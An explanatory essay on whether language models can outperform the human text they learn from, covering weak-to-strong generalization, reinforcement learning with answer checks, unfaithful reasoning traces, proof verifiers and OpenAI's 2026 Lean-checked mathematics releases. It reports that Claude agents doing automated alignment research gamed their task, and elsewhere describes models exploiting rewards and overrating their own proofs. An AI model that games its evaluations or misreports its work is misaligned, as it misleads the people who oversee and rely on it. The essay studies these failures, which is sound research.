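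Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose 90 people each post the same wrong claim about tax law once, while five tax lawyers each explain the correct rule 30 times. The training data contains 150 correct examples and 90 wrong ones. In the simulation, models approached perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. However, the simulation appears to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so it didn't fully test selection against a widely shared misconception.

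Generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. If one expert knows who wrote a song and another knows where that person was born, a model that has learned from both might work out the songwriter's birthplace. A model tested on such questions got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. It got more than 60% right when it wrote down the intermediate step, such as the songwriter's name.

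Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills. All three routes explain how a model can know more or make fewer mistakes than any one person, but not how it could come to reject an inference that everyone in its training data accepts.

### When the mistakes agree

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared scattered errors with shared ones. He trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

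Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that only copied its data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters.

| | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability share of the correct solution | 59.0% | 48.8% |
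| Problems solved when the model picks the likeliest text | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The models partly filtered out the random errors but not the false rule. With the false rule, the correct solution's share was 48.8% rather than 50%, partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%. The contrast also held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a false rule. When the false rule appeared in 80% of the solutions instead of half, models preferred it 90% of the time, so they amplified the majority view, as a majority vote does.

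An earlier version of the study reported much stronger filtering because it compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. If the correct solution has 50% of the probability and ten wrong ones have 5% each, the correct one wins every comparison even though the model has only copied its data. Krestnikov withdrew several claims based on that measure.

In one exception, models favored the correct solution (55.6%) over a consistent false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Nobody yet knows which properties of a false rule determine whether a model will filter it out. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and real text rarely divides as neatly into right and wrong versions.

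### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied imitation of a single flawed source. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

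Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60%, so its PGR would be zero.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The team also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

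The students still copied some mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the teacher's errors on at least 10% of questions. Larger students copied fewer errors, but when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors too.

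Theorists have since worked out parts of the explanation, mostly for simple networks. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student dampens the teacher's random noise, but whatever the teacher can't represent at all limits how well the student can do. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found a setting where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher's calibration also limits the student's.

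Something must also stop the student from copying its teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three obstacles from earlier work: greater capacity than the teacher, training that favors simpler solutions, and stopping training early. It adds a fourth, a shortage of examples, which can leave the student without enough information to reproduce the teacher's errors. Stopping early can matter even when examples are plentiful. In the networks analyzed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student corrected wrong labels early on but could get worse with further training.

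By 2026, AI agents were doing some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days. But Anthropic reported that the agents had gamed the task in ways it had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains also disappeared in production.

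These experiments probably overstate how well a model can avoid copying human mistakes. The larger models had already learned much of what they knew from a vast amount of human text, which was a better source than the small models that taught them. Burns and colleagues also warn that a small model's errors may be hard for a large model to imitate, while future models will probably be very good at predicting human errors.

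### Human fallacies in language models

Researchers can compare models with people directly on syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM 2 models, which had learned only by predicting text. On syllogisms that had a valid conclusion, people gave one about half the time, and the best model did so about 75% of the time.

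On most of the syllogisms that people found hard, different people gave different wrong answers. But some wrong answers were very common. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist who isn't a baker may still be a chemist. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, namely the bakers (assuming there are any). Only 3% of people's answers were correct. The PaLM 2 models had the same weakness, and their accuracy on this syllogism could even fall as they got larger.

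Both people and the models were also reluctant to answer "nothing follows", which is the right answer for 37 of the 64 syllogisms. The reluctance was stronger in the models, which almost never gave that answer. A majority vote would exaggerate a common reluctance in this way, though the prompt also contributed.

Later models do much better. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed. Six models were right more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. They also measured belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, such as "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines." One small model's accuracy was 46.9 percentage points lower when logic and believability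 conflicted. For the four best models, the difference was less than two points.

Current models also seem harder to fool than people in ordinary arguments. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged comments containing fallacies more strictly than people did. People were especially lenient when comments were labeled as human-written. These results don't show what imitation alone can do, because developers also train such models with human feedback and reinforcement learning.

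*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six human decision biases. Each model received 30 management scenarios in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it, appeared in the human direction. Four other biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of wording that emphasizes gains or losses.

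Thinking longer did not reliably reduce any of this. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Models may have overcorrected after learning from the many books and articles that warn against famous biases, though Kraishan's experiment can't show this. A reversed bias is still a mistake, because an irrelevant detail changes the answer.

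### Errors that nobody has caught

A model that imitates people can avoid slips that differ from person to person if it gives its most common answer. It can also avoid misconceptions that experts have corrected often enough in writing. It tends to repeat mistakes that most of its sources share, and can make them more often than those sources do.

Psychologists can test only for mistakes that somebody has already recognized, so studies of human fallacies underestimate how many mistakes a model could not learn to correct from human text. Logicians had explained the valid syllogisms in print long before anyone trained a language model, so a model could learn the right answers from them even if most people get them wrong. But the text contains no correction for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

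A model trained on all the mathematics written by 1700 might have made fewer slips than the mathematicians of the time and combined their results in useful ways. But there would have been no definition of a limit for it to copy, and its training would have rewarded it for dropping Newton's infinitesimal o at the end of the calculation, as those mathematicians did.

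## What changes when training rewards checked results?

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward gives a model credit only for attempts that pass a mechanical check, so it can correct even a mistake that most people make. Suppose a model correctly answers a trick question in three of ten attempts. If a program marks the attempts against an answer key, training makes responses like those three more likely and responses like the other seven less so. After enough rounds, the model can be right nearly every time on a question that most of the people whose writing it learned from got wrong.

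### One training step

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a competition problem whose answer is 73. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to the same problem, here four. A program compares each final answer with 73 and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each solution then gets a score called its advantage:

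A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the average of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. If one of the four solutions is right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.433. The right solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right solution more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

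Because the program never looks at the steps, the 1.73 applies to all of the right solution's text, including any mistakes in it.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that problem. This happens often with hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer about 92% of the time (0.99⁸).

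### Learning without human solutions

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 how far this kind of learning can go. It started from random play, learned Go only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Because it didn't learn from human games, it wasn't limited to the level of human play. But winning is a check only on the result. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, and the ring attack still exposed positions that it badly misjudged.

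The Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to replicate human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the examples, which is close to Zhu's ceiling claim. So they gave their model problems, rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a fixed layout, and showed it no worked solutions at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

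R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues also trained a version that started from thousands of examples of more humanlike reasoning. An early form of it scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which they attribute to the small number of examples. More training, including reinforcement learning, raised its score to 79.8%.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, replaces the answer key with a proof assistant, Lean. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a network that proposes the next step of a Lean proof and estimates how much work remains, and a search that tries the most promising steps. The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people wrote in Lean, and after that mainly from its own attempts.

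Those attempts needed far more problems than people had ever put into Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations may have changed the meaning, but this did little harm. A mistranslated statement is still precise, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it, and Lean checked every success.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored at silver-medal level, though it took days. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

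All three systems learned from an explicit standard, so they don't show that AI can learn sound reasoning without any formal standard. The standard covered only results for AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero, and whole proofs for AlphaProof. But nobody had to define which ideas are worth trying or when to abandon an approach. The systems learned those skills because using them led to results that passed. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the method as fundamentally limited to checkable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Reasoning about when to stop trusting a subway map, for example, has no answer key and needs some other guide.

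### New reasoning or better selection?

ARC Prize wrote that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck". But unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text. Reinforcement learning might have taught the model new ways to reason or made it use its best existing ones more often.

Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

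pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is more than 99%. So the model can solve the problem, even though it usually fails. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, it should raise pass@256 as well as pass@1.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning often doesn't improve a language model's capacity to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

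| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was much more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it solved slightly fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, the base model, which had not had this training, solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed and missed four that its base model had solved.

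Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate the long solutions of a stronger model. It clearly beat its base model at every k. In this comparison, imitation expanded what a model could do and reinforcement learning did not, which is nearly the opposite of what the ceiling claim would suggest. Imitation had this effect because the stronger model's solutions contained reasoning that the student lacked.

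Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model doesn't keep discovering new strategies. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible actions, which is vastly larger in language than in Go. Almost any text far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward, so training mostly reinforces what the base model already writes occasionally.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the loss of solvable problems to those that the base model rarely solves. Most groups of attempts at such a problem contain no success, so they don't reinforce the rare good solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the good solution can disappear before training reinforces it. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behavior on the rarely solved problems, it performed better than with ordinary training, whether it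 had one attempt or many.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates how well base models reason, because some of their right answers come from bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed clearly ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on a test with many physics problems.

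Yue's team had foreseen this objection and read some solutions by hand. They looked at the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24. But one of the two base-model solutions they printed as correct contains errors that are easy to miss. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 people own all four of the items listed. The right equation is 2,024 − 905 − 3X = 900, which gives X = 73. The model wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the answer is still 73.

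Berkeley objected that the calculus worked in just this way. The model had the right method, so a generous reader might accept the solution, but a strict one would not. The solution also gives some support to Yue's side. Earlier in it, the model got a negative number of residents, rejected this as impossible and started again. The model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider may also have been present in its base model.

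### Where the dispute stands

A controlled experiment suggests that both sides were partly right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those and on longer problems by up to 42%. An attempt counted only if its steps were right, so lucky answers can't explain the gain. Training on much harder problems did not work, presumably because the models almost never succeeded, so there was almost nothing to reinforce.

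Solving longer problems this way means combining familiar steps in longer chains. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked instead for a new strategy. They taught a small model arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Some puzzles gave the starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backward.

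After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that had learned only one of these strategies leveled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy. Models that had seen both got at least 95% right, mostly because they learned which strategy to use for which puzzle. No model invented a new strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the skills it trained, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new kind of solution.

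A few worked examples can help a model learn to solve problems that training with rewards alone doesn't. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points across five models. They then chose 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what each model could solve, showed the model a teacher's solutions, and then trained it with rewards. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

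For small models, the evidence in 2026 suggests that rewards teach a model to choose better among the strategies it has and to use them in longer chains, but that new strategies mostly come from examples. This may not hold for the largest models, because the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters and none could have written the new mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. Choosing and combining known strategies may also achieve a great deal, since a new proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in an order that nobody has tried.

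The ceiling claim fails on either view. If a base model finds a good solution once in 50 attempts and training makes that solution its usual one, the model can become more reliable than the people it learned from, even if it has learned nothing new. The check identifies which attempts are right, which more copying would not do.

### Right answers through invalid steps

An answer key can correct faulty reasoning only when the faults lead to wrong answers. Newton, for example, calculated derivatives by dividing by a small quantity, o, and then dropping the terms that still contained it, as if o were zero. Rewards for correct derivatives would not have taught a model trained in 1700 to avoid this step, because the derivatives came out right.

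Faults in reasoning often lead to wrong answers, so a theorem by Wen and colleagues assumes that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Suppose valid solutions are right 90% of the time, invalid ones are right 30% of the time, and one solution in five is valid. The average reward is then 0.42. In a large group, valid solutions have an average advantage of about 0.97 and invalid ones about −0.24, so training makes valid reasoning more common even though the program checks only the answers.

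This holds only on average. A shortcut that always gave the right answer on the training problems would receive more reward than careful reasoning that sometimes led to a wrong one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

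Competitions that grade full proofs exposed a gap between getting correct answers and reasoning soundly. The AIME requires only numerical answers, and by early 2025 the best models did very well on it. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), first released that March, tested 11 leading reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and found substantial weaknesses in their ability to write rigorous ones. By July, however, an advanced version of Google's Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO, according to an announcement cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). The IMO also grades full proofs, so this was an improvement in reasoning as well as in answers.

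The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning can still grow as problems get longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial grade-school problems so that a program could check every step. Among correct answers, the share with invalid steps was 0.5% for problems with 15 operations, 7.5% for 20 and 31.6% for 23. A right answer was therefore weakest as evidence of good reasoning on the hardest problems, where people would most want to rely on it. Training for twice as long made no difference. These models learned from worked solutions, so the gap isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

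### When the written steps don't matter

Even valid steps may have little to do with how a model gets its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) describes models trained from scratch on a formal solver's steps and solutions. Some models learned from the real steps, and others from corrupted steps unrelated to the problem they were paired with, but the solutions in the training data were always correct. The models trained on corrupted steps solved problems about as well as the others, and did better on problems unlike those in training.

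*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports a related experiment in which two small language models, already trained on ordinary text, learned to give good answers from examples that paired correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Right answers with wrong steps were common. In one comparison on bAbI, a set of simple reading questions, they made up 71.5% of the results, while 22.6% had both the answer and the steps right.

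It isn't clear why corrupted steps help. Extra text may simply let the network do more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. These were small models that learned by imitation on narrow tasks, and a long proof would be hard to get right if its steps didn't contribute to the result. But the experiments do show that a correct answer from a model trained on reasoning text doesn't prove that the model reasoned the way its own text suggests. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) raises two concerns in its title, that the steps may be impossible to verify and that they may not be what produced the answer.

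The second worry matters little for AlphaProof, since Lean checks the proof itself. It matters more when people use a model's written steps to predict how it will behave on other problems.

Developers can reduce the first problem by rewarding steps as well as answers. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this, their models exploited the reward less, reasoned better and became more accurate. They could check the steps because a program had generated every problem along with a complete record of how its quantities depended on one another. A proof in ordinary prose has no such record, so developers have turned to verifiers trained on proofs that people have graded.

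## Can a model learn what a correct proof is from graded examples?

Proofs written in ordinary prose are the clearest test of whether a model can learn a standard from people. Mathematicians grade these proofs by judgment, so a model trained on their grades learns a pre-formal standard. Unlike reasoning about subway maps or missed trains, proofs also have a formal criterion. Anyone who doubts a grade can translate the proof into Lean and see whether it passes Lean's checker.

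AI systems can now do much of this translation, which Hales writes became practical in 2026.

### From grades to a verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek, the company behind R1-Zero, trained a model this way. The company began with 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them and revised each one several times, but still made many mistakes. Mathematicians then graded a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

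The team used these grades to train a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives its own grade. If the experts' grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. For example, a verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof the experts had graded 0 would get a reward of 0.5.

The verifier also had written instructions, but they were short, and phrases such as "minor errors" take judgment to apply, as Ryle's maxims for chess do. One instruction required a proof that relied on a result from a published paper to prove that result too, which has little to do with logic. The verifier was therefore learning what these graders expected of a full written solution, and that standard is stricter in some ways than logical validity.

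This reward had the same weakness as an answer key, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. So experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a right grade based on an imaginary flaw received little or no reward.

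On proofs set aside for testing, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement in the criticisms may be smaller, because the team had trained the verifier to score well with this same meta-verifier.

### Rewarding a model for finding its own mistakes

Next came a generator, a model that writes proofs and gets the verifier's grade as its reward. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it judged its own work too leniently. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

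R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade for it, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's self-criticism. The table assumes m is 1, though m would probably be lower when the generator overlooks a flaw.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
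| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem still gets some reward for correctly explaining why its attempt fails, but none for presenting the attempt as complete. It gets the most reward for finding and fixing the flaws before it answers. This is close to training for calibration, except that the generator learns to match the verifier's assessment, which may be wrong.

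### When grading takes people too long

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and experts needed more time to find them. At first the team gave the experts several of the verifier's criticisms to speed up their work. Later it automated the grading:

1. The verifier reads each proof many times, starting afresh each time.
2. When a reading reports a flaw, the meta-verifier examines the report several times. The report counts only if most of these examinations confirm it.
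3. If enough confirmed reports support the lowest grade that any reading gave, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reading finds a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give an agreement rate.

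The procedure can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. Suppose the verifier detects a subtle flaw in one reading out of ten. It would pass the proof in most readings, but over 64 readings it would detect the flaw about six times, and confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Training on the corrected label then makes the verifier more likely to detect such flaws in a single reading. The verifier can therefore improve without new grades from people.

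But if the flaw goes undetected in every reading, the proof gets a 1, and training makes the verifier more likely to accept similar proofs. The verifier's standard for a correct proof then allows mistakes that neither it nor the experts can recognize.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

To test the final model on contest problems, the team had it write 64 proofs for each problem and check every proof 64 times. The model then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-ranked proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

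The model's ability to judge its own proofs matters more for Zhu's no-guarantee claim. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and on the other problems it usually identified the real flaws in its work. This is encouraging, but the model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, so only four proofs tested whether it would accept a flawed one.

A model that reads a proof 64 times can miss the same error every time, so its readings are not 64 independent checks. Members of a close-knit school of mathematicians often miss the same errors too.

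A few months earlier, at the July 2025 IMO, Google's Gemini and a general-purpose OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level in ordinary language. The OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points, equivalent to five perfect solutions. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems. A formal checker therefore gave no obvious advantage in the number of problems solved that year, although a Lean proof needs no grader to confirm its steps.

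### A wrong proof that looked right

Research proofs are harder to judge than olympiad proofs, where graders work from known solutions to fairly short problems. First Proof, a trial held in February 2026, used ten problems from experts' own research. At least two had been open for years before the experts solved them.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted the model's attempts on February 14. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind because of the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several other attempts were still under review.

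So OpenAI had at some point thought that at least six attempts were likely to be correct, and at least one of them was wrong. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that a main aim in training this model was to make it more rigorous, so that it could think for hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". On problem 2, neither the model's rigor nor the company's own review was enough to rule out a wrong proof.

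OpenAI's staff also contributed to the successes. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they asked it for clearer versions of some proofs after hearing from experts. They used ChatGPT to help with checking and, for some problems, chose the best of a few attempts. The company acknowledged that the evaluation was not properly controlled.

### The October release

OpenAI's next large set of results was less open to this kind of doubt. On August 1, 2026, it announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, none of which used "sorry", the command that makes Lean accept a step without a proof. But OpenAI chose which results to announce, and Willison (2026) notes that it had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

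The much larger release of October 6 contains 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. People can compare papers by the same model with and without a formal check, which makes the release a natural experiment, though an imperfect one because nobody assigned the Lean proofs at random. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, does not explain how the company trained the model. The papers therefore test whether a model can write correct proofs in prose, but they don't show how much it learned from graded examples.

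OpenAI initially counted Lean proofs for 300 (about 42%) of the 719 manuscripts that remained after three withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* put the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45% by November 12. The post is by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena Project, which promotes Lean.

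Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the sign error behind the withdrawals invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, and they considered this normal for research at this level.

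If Buzzard's 45% holds for the whole release, about 325 papers have Lean code and about 397 don't. All three withdrawn papers were among those without it. The published count doesn't separate the 14 repairs by group.

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the Lean papers are more reliable. They stem from one error, and even if Lean made no difference, a single error would have about a 55% chance of starting in a paper without Lean code. The better reason to trust the Lean papers is that Lean checks every step.

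### Why the error rate is hard to know

OpenAI selected which papers to release, so one error in 722 papers may reflect good checking rather than a model that seldom makes mistakes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covers about 9% of them. If the model had also written convincing but wrong proofs for 400 of the remaining problems, and OpenAI's checks had caught them all, the public record would look the same.

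Selection also affects the comparison between the two groups. Short, conventional proofs may be easier both to get right and to translate into Lean. If an attempt to formalize a proof uncovers a mistake, the developer can fix or drop the paper before releasing it. Either effect would make the papers with Lean proofs look better than the others for reasons that have little to do with how the model wrote them. OpenAI's announcement does not give the most useful figure, which is the number of prose proofs that failed when someone tried to formalize them.

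Uneven scrutiny matters just as much. OpenAI withdrew the three papers within a day, long before anyone could have read the whole release. If experts had closely checked only 40 of the papers without Lean code when the sign error was found, the error rate would be 2.5%, not 0.25%. Readers also have more reason to look for mistakes in a paper that no machine has checked. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

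Two papers from the release show how much the grounds for trust can differ. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Lean has verified the proof, and Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes only nine lines. The other paper is about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the same release, and nobody had confirmed those two by October 10. The sign error had just shown how a mistake in one paper can invalidate others that depend on it.

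Even a Lean proof, which is conclusive about the theorem, is only indirect evidence that the model's written reasoning was sound. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument by human mathematicians and proved the same theorem a different way. An AI system that formalizes a paper can also switch to a different proof and leave the faulty argument in the prose version.

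### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Buzzard's experience shows that Lean can catch errors a mathematician misses. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a Xena Project post from the summer of 2026, he describes asking two AI models to explain a topic he needed for his own work. He read the explanation and noticed nothing wrong. A company's formalization tool then found that one of the claims in the explanation was false and produced an explicit counterexample. Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the claim wrong instead of merely failing to verify the argument.

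That July, a colleague told Buzzard that an OpenAI model had answered a 60-year-old question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, and sent Buzzard a 12-page proof. Buzzard refused to read it, because he doesn't read informal mathematics written by AI. Four hours later the colleague sent 1,076 lines of Lean written by an Anthropic model. Buzzard checked the result in less than five minutes, without following the argument. He confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that it used only definitions from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and that Lean accepted the proof.

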